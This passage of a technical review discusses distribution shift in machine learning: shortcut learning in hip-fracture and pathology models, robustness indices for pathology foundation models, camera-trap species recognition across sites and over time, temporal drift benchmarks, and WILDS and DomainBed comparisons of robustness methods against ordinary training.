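Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, changed the test set but kept the images and the training set the same. They trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Using the same images, other models could predict all 19 of the patient and hospital variables the researchers tried, including the scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79).

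The researchers matched each of the 207 test images that showed a fracture with a fracture-free image from a patient who was similar in certain respects. If the model recognized fractures themselves, this matching should have made little difference to its performance.

| Images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
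| Also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched by scanner, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing. Its apparent accuracy came from recognizing the kind of patient who tends to have a fracture and how the hospital handles such patients. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

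A model can avoid this reliance. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test with an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and others, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match. The Australian model first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removes markers at the edges, and kept far more detail than the Mount Sinai model. It also had more training images, a higher share of fractures and more carefully checked labels. The Mount Sinai model had only 572 training images with a fracture and used general features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

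The study did not test at a new hospital, so it does not establish that these correlations are spurious in the sense used here. A recent fall probably predicts a fracture everywhere. But even a stable correlation can mislead a doctor who already knows about the fall and treats the model's output as independent evidence. In a simulation of this, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

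### Age, sex and other patient traits

Networks can also identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and DeGrave and colleagues found that they can still do so at new hospitals. If more men than women test positive at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can use sex to improve its accuracy without detecting the disease. At a hospital with a different ratio, using sex no longer helps or makes the network less accurate.

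Evidence that networks exploit patient traits such as age and sex is mixed. Matching patients on these traits hardly affected the hip-fracture model. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found that sex served as a harmful shortcut in their intensive-care experiment, but they had planted an extreme correlation. They could remedy it by deleting the sex column from the records, which is impossible with X-rays because the network can infer sex from the anatomy.

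Hospital traces in pathology slides remain detectable even when patients are demographically similar. *Hospital-specific bias in patch-based pathology models* (Zhang, 2025) used breast cancer slides from four hospitals and included only white women aged 60 to 79. A classifier trained on features from the foundation model UNI identified the hospital with an AUC of 0.95.

These studies all tested research models retrospectively. They show which spurious correlations a network can exploit, but not how often those correlations cause systems in routine clinical use to make wrong diagnoses.

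### Measuring the hospital's influence in pathology

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index to measure whether biology or the hospital matters more in the features that a pathology foundation model computes for each patch of a slide. For every patch, it takes the 50 patches with the most similar features and computes

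R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same hospital)

with both numbers totalled over all patches. A value above 1 means that similar patches share a cancer type more often than a hospital.

"Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences" tested ten models on 2,000 tissue image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. It scored each model on a robustness index, where a value above 1 means that the model's features reflect biology more strongly than the medical centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could predict the medical centre from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

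The successor to this index is part of PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It counts only neighbours that match the patch in one respect and not the other. If SO is the number with the same class from other hospitals, and OS the number with other classes from the same hospital, the index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

The newer index, RI, runs from 0 to 1, and biology dominates above 0.5. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 25 match in both class and hospital, 5 only in class, 15 only in hospital, and 5 in neither. The older index, R, divides the neighbours that match in class by those that match in hospital, which gives 30/40 = 0.75. RI divides the neighbours that match only in class by those that match in exactly one respect, which gives 5/20 = 0.25. The values are not interchangeable, but the two indices always agree on which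 influence is stronger, since R exceeds 1 exactly when RI exceeds 0.5.

Even the conclusion about a model can depend on the benchmark. UNI2-h scored just below 1 on the older index but averages 0.757 on PathoROB. The difference cannot be due to the formulas, so it must come from the choice of images, the number of neighbours or how the features were extracted.

PathoROB covers 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that developed it with Aignostics, all 20 models had robustness deficits, and the hospital could be identified from their features with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 from an earlier version of the PathoROB study, along with a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data.

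More data therefore seems to help, but the correlation does not show why. BIFOLD reports that the best models were larger and had more diverse training data, or had learned from text as well as images, but 20 models are too few to separate these influences. Carretero and colleagues also found that models trained with text resisted planted hospital correlations best. However, *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which features reflected the medical centre and scanner more than biology, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model. *Atlas 2* (2026) ranks its developers' own models as the most robust. Aignostics produced both Atlas 2 and part of the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

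The index also has technical weaknesses. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined it on slides from the Dutch hospitals that supply Camelyon17, using 11 neighbours per patch. Most patches had only neighbours that matched them in both respects, and these patches contribute nothing to the score, so it rested on 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model.

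Their alternative scores each patch by comparing its average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals with its average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. The score is positive if the first group is closer. Thirteen of 20 models had a positive median, but the hospital dominated for some patches in all 20, from 9% of patches in the best model to 99% in the worst. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95), so the index's flaws matter more for assessing individual patches than for comparing models.

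### From features to decisions

A classifier doesn't necessarily use all the information in its features. In the scanner example from the first section, the classifier would ignore the mark if the mark matched the label only half the time in training, even though it would be just as easy to read from the image. Whether the hospital influences a diagnosis therefore depends on the classifier's training data as well as on the foundation model. This is why accuracy fell when Carretero and colleagues strengthened the link between hospital and class, even though the features stayed the same.

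Measurements by Grisi and colleagues show that we can conclude little from the presence of hospital information alone. The table gives the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers on the Dutch slides.

| Model | Tumour or normal | Hospital | RI | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 |
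| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 |

All four models reveal the hospital almost perfectly, but they differ greatly in how strongly it shapes the features. Across 20 models, those that revealed the hospital slightly less tended to have better margins (rank correlation −0.94).

De Jong and colleagues traced classification errors to the influence of the medical centre. They took patches of breast and colon cancer that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong type and looked at the neighbours responsible. If the features did not depend on the medical centre, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest neighbours did. This is evidence that the classifier used information about the centre, but a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot learn to ignore part of the features. For classifiers with trained weights,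 Grisi and colleagues report that models with higher margins lost less accuracy when a shortcut was available. BIFOLD describes a classifier that classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

A model whose features strongly identify the source slide can still perform relatively well on new slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate cancer, using nine slides from nine patients. The features of HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, identified the slide most accurately (90.3%). HistoEncoder also had the highest accuracy on slides left out of training (59.7%) and the smallest gap in accuracy between familiar and new slides. Virchow2's features identified the slide less accurately (81.0%), but its accuracy on new slides was only 47.2%. Better features for the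 task can apparently compensate for more irrelevant information. The evidence is limited because there were only nine slides, and it doesn't cover differences between hospitals because all the slides came from one.

### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner differences

Two groups reported in 2026 that a short round of extra training makes existing foundation models more robust. In July, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*). In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reported gains of 0.048 to 0.366 for seven models using SPECTRA. Five models appear in both studies. The table uses the starting values from the July study, which differ from the November values by at most 0.011.

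| Model | Index before | After the July method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

SPECTRA uses a public set of tissue samples that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners, so the same spot appears under 91 conditions. Training takes a spot i under one condition and asks the model to find it among 900 spots under another. With s_ij as the similarity between the features of spot i under the first condition and spot j under the second, the basic loss is

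−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where τ = 0.07. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognizing either does not help to pick the right spot. The model has to rely on the tissue. Training changes only a small set of added weights, less than 5% of the model's size, and the best versions emerged after 100 to 200 steps.

Performance on other tasks mostly improved. On 38 slide-classification tasks, the average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. But on one set of patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The predicted probabilities also became less reliable for four of the seven models.

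The drop in score on TCGA is hard to interpret. Each site code in that collection belongs to a single combination of institution and cancer type, so a model that recognizes the site can infer the cancer type. Fine-tuning may have removed this shortcut, in which case the lower score is more accurate, or it may have removed useful biological information. Only tests at hospitals outside the collection could show which happened. The gains in the index are also somewhat inflated, because the developers used the index to decide which version of each model to keep.

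Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, and their averages support this. Scores on slide-level tasks rose for all ten models. Some individual results got worse. For example, UNI2-h's score with a simple classifier on patches fell from 86.3 to 85.5. Their most persuasive result concerns five Dutch hospitals that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features grouped patches from these hospitals partly by hospital and not at all by the presence of cancer. Afterwards, the reverse was true. Waiv, the company behind the work, has released two of the models. According to the SPECTRA paper, Waiv had not described the training method as of September 2026, so other groups cannot check it or apply it to the remaining models.

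Other approaches leave the foundation model unchanged and correct its features. Zhang trained a small additional network to keep disease information while making the hospital hard to predict. For UNI, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, and accuracy on two types of breast cancer stayed at 93%. Zhang did not test the corrected features at an unseen hospital, so the benefit for diagnosis is unproven. BIFOLD reports that corrections of this kind substantially reduce hospital-driven errors but do not eliminate them, which is a better result than Carretero and colleagues got with ComBat.

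Varying the training slides may achieve part of the same effect at less expense. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different staining.

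## Field evidence across places and over time

A wildlife camera photographs the same scene for months, and a few species dominate its images. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition Over Time*, examined 546 cameras and found that the two most common species account for about 71% of a camera's images on average. The most common species must make up at least half of that share, so a network that recognized only the background and always named the species most often seen there would be right about at least 35% of images on average. At a new camera, this shortcut can fail through diversity shift, if the background is unfamiliar, or correlation shift, if the background resembles a training camera's but the animals differ.

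### Known and new cameras

Beery and colleagues were the first to measure the loss clearly. Their 20 cameras stood in one region and recorded a similar mix of species, so the main difference between them was location. At the cameras that supplied training data, they drew training and test images from interleaved days, because splitting at a single date would have added a seasonal shift.

The error rates of 19% at known cameras and 41% at new ones are for whole photographs. When the photographs were cropped around the animals, the rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping out most of the background more than halved both rates, but the rate at new cameras was still more than twice the rate at known ones. The crops still contain some background, and lighting and viewing angle also vary between cameras, so this comparison does not show how much of the extra error at new cameras the background causes.

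Other early work found similar losses in accuracy. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a study by Schneider and others in which the best of six networks was 95.6% accurate at the Canadian park locations that supplied its training data and 68.7% accurate elsewhere.

### From Africa to North America

*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested a much larger move, from the Serengeti to the American Southwest. It used CLIP, which compares an image with text descriptions and can therefore choose among species absent from its training data. Researchers often specialize CLIP by adding an adapter, a small set of trainable layers. The American images come from Beery and colleagues' collection, which has separate test sets for the cameras that supplied its training data and for its other cameras.

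| Model | Further training | Serengeti | American training cameras | Other American cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | – | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 84.8% | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| CLIP with adapter | American Southwest | – | 79.5% | 69.1% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | Serengeti | 69.5% | 43.7% | 40.2% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 90.7% | 50.1% | 40.0% |

The drop from 84.8% to 16.2% can be split like the gaps in WILDS. An adapter trained on American images reaches 69.1% on the last test set, so about 16 points of the 69-point drop reflect harder images and 53 reflect training on the wrong continent. On the other American test set, training on the wrong continent lowers accuracy by 52 points. Some of this loss comes from new species, because the African data have 46 classes and the American data have a different set of 16. The experiment does not separate the effect of new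 species from that of new backgrounds.

Training on the Serengeti images also made CLIP less accurate on the American images than it had been with no wildlife training. Even the original CLIP, which had trained on neither collection, was 4.5 points less accurate on the last test set than on the other American one. Images from the "new" cameras therefore seem to be somewhat harder in themselves, which may also explain part of the loss that Beery and colleagues measured.

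WildIng adds text to reduce the dependence on backgrounds, since a description of an animal's coat or horns should hold on any continent. One model describes the animal in each photograph, and ChatGPT writes descriptions of each species. WildIng then scores a species by averaging two similarities, one between the photograph and the species description and one between the two descriptions.

The benefit of the added text is small. With only the image features and simple text labels, accuracy was already 46.7% and 37.2% on the two American test sets. WildIng's accuracy also depends heavily on how the species descriptions are worded, and descriptions from three other language models lowered it to at most 30% and 23%. The table's score for the Serengeti comes from a version with more extensive training, so the drop from 90.7% is between two different models.

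### Models for one region

Two studies from late 2026 tested models built for a single region. Both use a general detector, MegaDetector, to find each animal, then a second network to identify its species from the cropped image.

Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune, a classifier of European animals, for the United Kingdom, using 42,719 image crops covering 28 classes. The resulting model, DeepFaune-UK, had a macro F1 of 0.99 on held-out crops from the same archive. The outside test used 20,212 images from a citizen-science project, including empty ones.

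| Model | Exact species | With DeepFaune's coarser labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet, a global model | 59.0% | 73.4% |

The regional models' large lead in the first column is mostly due to DeepFaune's less specific labels. For example, DeepFaune labels both red and grey squirrels "squirrel", which counts as an error when the test requires the exact species. When such answers count as correct, the regional models have no advantage over the latest version of DeepFaune.

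Some errors suggest a problem with the new sites. Version 1.2 labelled 407 roe deer, or 7.6% of them, as fallow deer, a species in its training data but absent from the outside images. Version 1.3, which starts from a newer version of DeepFaune, reduced the number to 126. More local data did not help, possibly because more images from the same archive add few new backgrounds. Average accuracy under the coarser labels was 88.7% with a tenth of the crops and 87.9% with all of them.

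Even a separate collection can overlap with the training data. Fergus found that 1,039 of the original 21,640 outside images were exact copies of images in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one. Both versions still scored about 90% on images from the 26 contributors with no such copies.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports similar accuracy for sub-Saharan Africa. A model trained on 52,292 images from the region correctly identified the species in 90.1% of images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, countries that contributed no training data. SpeciesNet scored 53.0%, mainly because it gave a species-level answer for only 57% of images. Those answers were right 93.6% of the time.

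The regional model's accuracy was 91.3% in desert, 89.4% in savanna and 89.7% in woodland. Fergus takes this as a sign that the model does not rely on the backgrounds of any one habitat. This is limited evidence because all three datasets were new to the model, and a model that lost the same amount of accuracy at every new site would show the same pattern.

Two other models, which find and name animals in a single step, were trained on the same regional data but scored only about 55%. They found no animal in roughly a quarter of the images, while the two-stage model missed only 1.6%. However, the two-stage model's detector had been trained on millions of images from many projects, so the model's advantage may come from more varied training data as well as from the two-stage design.

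### The same camera over time

Ecologists often keep a camera in one place and need a model that stays accurate there. Jeon and colleagues built the StreamTrap benchmark to test this. It covers 546 cameras from 17 collections, and each camera has more than 1,000 usable images spanning at least six months. The images are split into intervals of about 30 days. At each step, a model may train on all the labelled images so far and is then tested on the next interval. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the intervals.

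Without any training on the individual cameras, BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on images of living things, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. These results assume that the user can supply a list of the species at each site. At ten cameras, replacing that list with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark cut accuracy from 82.5% to 37.8%. The accuracy of a version that kept learning from each camera's images fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%.

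Learning from a camera's own images can also do harm, as a comparison at 20 cameras shows.

| Model | Average accuracy | Cameras where it did worse than unmodified BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, unmodified | 75.8% | – |
| Naive updating | 53.2% | 20 |
| Better updating recipe | 82.2% | 5 |
| Better recipe, training images from all intervals | 90.4% | 0 |

Naive updating means ordinary training of the whole network on all the labelled images so far. At one camera, it lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 11.4%.

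The better recipe changes two things. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. It also replaces the usual loss with the balanced softmax loss

−log [ n_y exp(η_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(η_c) ]

where η_c is the network's score for species c, n_c is the number of training images of that species, and y is the correct species. Suppose that a camera has 900 images of deer and ten of foxes. The factor n_c gives deer an advantage of log(900/10) = 4.5 in log-odds during training, so the network does not have to build that advantage into its scores. Predictions use the scores without the factor, which removes the preference for deer.

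In a test that used training images from all intervals, combining LoRA with the new loss raised accuracy from 85.9% with naive training to 90.3%, but accuracy was only 86.0% with LoRA alone and 85.1% with the new loss alone.

### Why updating fails

Jeon and colleagues blame class imbalance and changes over time in both the species and the backgrounds. To measure the harm without change over time, they trained a model for each camera on images from all its intervals. With naive training, this model still did worse than unmodified BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras. Change over time cannot be the main reason, since the training and test images cover the same intervals. The more likely cause is that most species have few images. With the better recipe, the model did worse than unmodified BioCLIP 2 at 72 cameras.

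Even with the better recipe, models trained only on past intervals score 8.2 points lower across the 20 cameras than models trained on all intervals. Jeon and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to change between intervals. The gap probably overstates the effect of that change, because the model trained on all intervals also has more training images, especially compared with a model trained on only the first month.

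They measure the change in species by adding up the changes in each species' share from one interval to the next:

TCDS = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_j Σ_c |p_j^c − p_{j+1}^c|

Here p_j^c is the share of species c in interval j, and n is the number of intervals. If deer fall from 70% to 40% of the images and foxes rise from 30% to 60%, that step contributes 0.6. Two example cameras in the paper have averages of 0.77 and 0.12.

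A fixed model's score falls when the next interval contains species with few or no images in its training data. A change in species proportions alone does not lower the score, because the test weights every species equally.

Changes in background are harder to assess. Jeon and colleagues show how vegetation, light and weather vary at a single camera, but do not measure this variation or its effect on accuracy. At six cameras, even the better recipe, with images from all intervals, scored more than 10 points below unmodified BioCLIP 2. They trace these failures to large differences between training and test images; for example, one set was mostly daytime photographs and the other mostly night-time ones. Visual conditions matter at those cameras, but the failures could come from either unfamiliar images or a spurious correlation.

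An older model sometimes does better than the latest one on the next interval, perhaps because seasons recur. At 50 other cameras, the better recipe averaged 79.8%, and choosing the best past or current model for each interval raised this to 86.1%. That choice uses the test labels, so no one could make it in practice.

Deciding when to update is also difficult. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, models that stopped learning after the first quarter of the intervals averaged 73.1% on later images, compared with 76.2% for models that never learned from the camera. Models that stopped after three quarters averaged 82.7%, but on a shorter remaining period. Simple rules for deciding whether to update, based on the model's confidence or on changes in its features, did about as well as guessing.

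### Dated portraits, papers and news

Written texts and photographs of people also change over time. Yao and others published the Wild-Time benchmark in 2022 to measure how much model performance drops as a result. Its datasets include American yearbook portraits, satellite images, news articles and research papers, all dated. Models train on data from earlier years and predict labels for later ones.

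Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, report that performance fell by roughly 20% when models classified later research papers by subject. Neither domain generalization methods nor continual learning, which updates a model while trying to preserve what it has learned, reduced this drop much.

A more ambitious idea is to predict how a model's weights will change and use the predicted weights in advance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on news articles and four Wild-Time datasets. Let θ_t be the weights after training on period t, and θ_{t−Δt} the weights at an earlier time. Extrapolation continues the recent trend:

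θ_future = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_{t−Δt}) / Δt

where α sets the size of the step. They also tried averaging past models and shrinking all the weights of the latest model towards zero. They chose settings such as α from past data only, whereas some earlier studies had used data from the future.

None of these methods consistently did better than using the latest model. Shrinking the weights helped slightly on news but not on Wild-Time, and extrapolation usually did worse than leaving the model unchanged. To understand why, Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best α for summarizing news. The best value varied from month to month and was sometimes negative, which means a step back towards the older model would have worked better than a step forward. IRM, Group DRO and CORAL showed no consistent advantage on Wild-Time either.

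Recent data did help. A language model that stopped training in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity on later news than one updated every month. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The models in these experiments were small, with at most 770 million parameters for the language tasks.

### How architectures differ

Holzinger and Colletti compared types of neural network on yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews and research papers. For each cutoff period, they trained every network on all data up to that period and tested it on every period. The networks ranged from simple ones without built-in assumptions about images or text to large pretrained ones, of which they trained only a small final part.

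Networks that exploited localized, highly informative features were the most accurate in the training period but lost accuracy fastest afterwards. The frozen pretrained networks started lower and declined more gradually. Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that the details that best identify the label in one period are often the ones that change most.

A slower decline does not necessarily mean higher accuracy in later years, because the frozen networks start from lower accuracy. Their pretraining images also probably include photographs from later decades, which a developer in 1970 could not have had. This may give the networks an advantage on later hairstyles and clothes.

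### Separating the causes of a drop over time

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of images from its training years and 70% of images from five years later. A tenth of the later images show new species, and the model gets all of these wrong. It classifies 78% of the rest correctly, while a model retrained on later images classifies 85% of those same images correctly. Of the 20 percentage points lost, about 8 then come from new species, 5 from images that are harder even for the retrained model, and 7 from training on earlier images instead of later ones.

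Separating the last two causes takes the same test-to-test comparison as in WILDS, with a model retrained on the later data. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn this comparison into a score. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy in year τ of a model trained on data from year t. Their temporal adaptation score is

TAS_t = Σ_k A(t, t + k) / Σ_k A(t + k, t + k)

where k runs over the following years. A score of 100% means that the old model does as well as models retrained for each later year.

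One model trained to tell male from female students in the yearbook portraits, using data from around 1970, was about 99% accurate on portraits from its own year and 77% accurate on later ones. Its adaptation score was about 90%, so retrained models must have averaged about 86%. By this measure, harder portraits account for roughly 13 of the 22 lost points and outdated training for the other 9.

The score compares each method with its own retrained versions, so a method can score higher by doing worse after retraining. This can make rankings misleading. On satellite images from the collection used in WILDS, a continual-learning method called Synaptic Intelligence scored 80.1% and fine-tuning on each new year's images scored 75.9%, but fine-tuning was slightly more accurate in future years, at 27.1% compared with 26.8%.

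Iovine and colleagues also estimate how long a model stays useful. Fine-tuned models lasted an average of 5.1 years, but a model needed only 60% of a retrained model's accuracy to count as useful. The average time until a drop became clearly detectable was 6.4 years. Eight of the ten cases showed no such drop within the six years of observation and were counted as seven years in that average.

A fair comparison with a retrained model also requires similar amounts of training data. In Holzinger and Colletti's table, the entries in each column share a test period, so the difficulty of the period cannot explain the differences between them. But the later models were trained on more data as well as more recent data, and part of their advantage may come from the larger amount.

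Retraining with equal amounts of data still does not measure how much of the lost accuracy comes from a spurious correlation. In the scanner example, accuracy falls from 95% to 50% where the mark is uninformative, and a model retrained there would reach 80% by following the shadow. Someone comparing the 95% with the 80% would attribute 15 of the 45 lost points to harder data, although the shadow is as informative as before and only the shortcut has disappeared. Something similar could happen with the yearbook portraits if hairstyles became a weaker guide to a student's sex. Testing for this would require editing the hair in the portraits, or matching male and female students by hairstyle, as Badgeley and colleagues matched patients.

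## Trials of remedies on natural shifts

When a model's accuracy drops at a new hospital or in a later year, the cause may be a spurious correlation, unfamiliar inputs or harder data, and a remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others. Few remedies have beaten ordinary training in direct comparisons on such natural shifts.

A remedy can raise accuracy on new (OOD) data without shrinking the gap between accuracy on familiar (ID) data and on new data, and it can shrink the gap without raising OOD accuracy. If it changes ID accuracy by a points and OOD accuracy by b points, the gap changes by a − b. For example, a remedy that lowers ID accuracy by five points and OOD accuracy by two shrinks the gap by three, even though the model is worse on both. Users at a new hospital benefit only from higher OOD accuracy.

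### The WILDS baselines

In 2021, Koh and colleagues compared ERM with IRM, Group DRO and CORAL on their ten datasets. In most of these datasets, the groups for Group DRO are the training domains.

CORAL compares the features that the network computes in different domains and ignores the labels. Let μ_d be the mean of the last-layer features in domain d and C_d their covariance matrix. Up to constant factors, CORAL minimizes

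average loss + λ Σ_{d<d′} ( ‖μ_d − μ_d′‖² + ‖C_d − C_d′‖² )

If staining gives a feature an average of 1 at one hospital and 3 at another, the difference adds 4 to the sum. The network can avoid this penalty by computing features that do not respond to stain. But the penalty can also apply to core features. A feature that is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue averages 0.5 at a hospital where half the patches show tumour and 0.1 at one where a tenth do. It adds about 0.19 to the sum even though it identifies tumours perfectly.

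The scores use the same metrics as the earlier table of accuracy drops.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
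| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, only CORAL on iWildCam scored above ERM, by 1.8 points. On Camelyon17, results vary so much between training runs that some of the differences may be due to chance. If each average comes from ten runs, as ERM's does, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about three points. Group DRO scored 1.9 points below ERM, which is well within that range, but CORAL scored 10.8 points below, which is outside it. Differing tumour rates cannot explain CORAL's result, because every hospital supplies equal numbers of patches with and without tumour.

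Koh and colleagues point out that CORAL and Group DRO were built for other problems. CORAL's designers assumed they would have unlabelled data from the test domain, and Group DRO's designers assumed that every test group also occurs in training.

CivilComments meets Group DRO's assumption because its test comments mention the same identities as its training comments. A model can therefore improve on the worst group by giving rare training examples more weight. CORAL and IRM also improved on this dataset, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the implementation, which likewise sampled rare groups more often. However, Group DRO reached 70.0%, barely above the 69.2% from class balancing alone.

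### DomainBed

Papers that propose remedies often use different networks and ways of choosing settings, so their results are hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) therefore introduced DomainBed, a common test of 14 methods on seven image datasets. One dataset contains coloured digits, one contains rotated digits, and one contains wildlife photographs from Beery and colleagues. The other four combine either several photo collections or photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches.

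The researchers held out one domain at a time for testing. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, training on 80% of each remaining domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 58,000 trained models. They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
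- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the one left out, and averages over all such choices. It then retrains on all the training domains with the best settings.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled data from the test domain, which a developer would not have.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
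|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their own table, leading ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. On the five datasets without digits, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%. Using CORAL instead of ERM with the larger network added only 1.3 points.

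Many remedies consist of ERM plus a penalty. If the hyperparameter search sets the penalty's weight close to zero, such a remedy is nearly the same as ERM, which can explain a near tie between them.

Most remedies also have little to correct in these datasets. In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that, except in Colored MNIST, a change of domain alters the images but probably not the right label for a given image. They later questioned whether the tasks were realistic, since a developer who needed to classify cartoons would simply label a few. On Colored MNIST, where the correlation reverses, IRM scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8% under test-domain validation, but 52.0% and 51.5% under training-domain validation.

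### Which data to tune on

DomainBed and WILDS give conflicting evidence about which validation data to use when choosing settings. In DomainBed, held-out data from the training domains worked better than a left-out domain. In WILDS, validation data from separate domains gave equal or higher out-of-distribution performance, including on Camelyon17.

Part of the disagreement comes from Colored MNIST, where leave-one-domain-out validation lowered ERM's accuracy from 51.5% to 36.7%. The dataset has only three environments, so setting aside one for testing and another for validation leaves one for training, and settings that suit a single environment may not suit two. Without Colored MNIST, ERM averages 69.1% with training-domain validation and 67.6% with leave-one-domain-out validation, a gap of 1.5 points instead of 3.4.

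Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains explains some of the remaining difference between WILDS and DomainBed. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, so another set of cameras is probably representative of later ones. Four styles of picture are too few and too different for one to represent another. The procedures also differ, since WILDS validates the same model that it later tests, whereas DomainBed validates models trained on fewer domains and then retrains.

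Choosing a remedy's settings requires an assumption about how the new domain resembles the old ones. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a remedy is incomplete unless its designers also specify how to choose its settings.

### Unlabelled data from the new environment

A hospital that adopts a tumour detector usually has many unlabelled slides of its own. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets to test whether such data help. Where possible, the examples come from the test domains. This makes the problem easier than domain generalization, because the developer knows where the model will be used.

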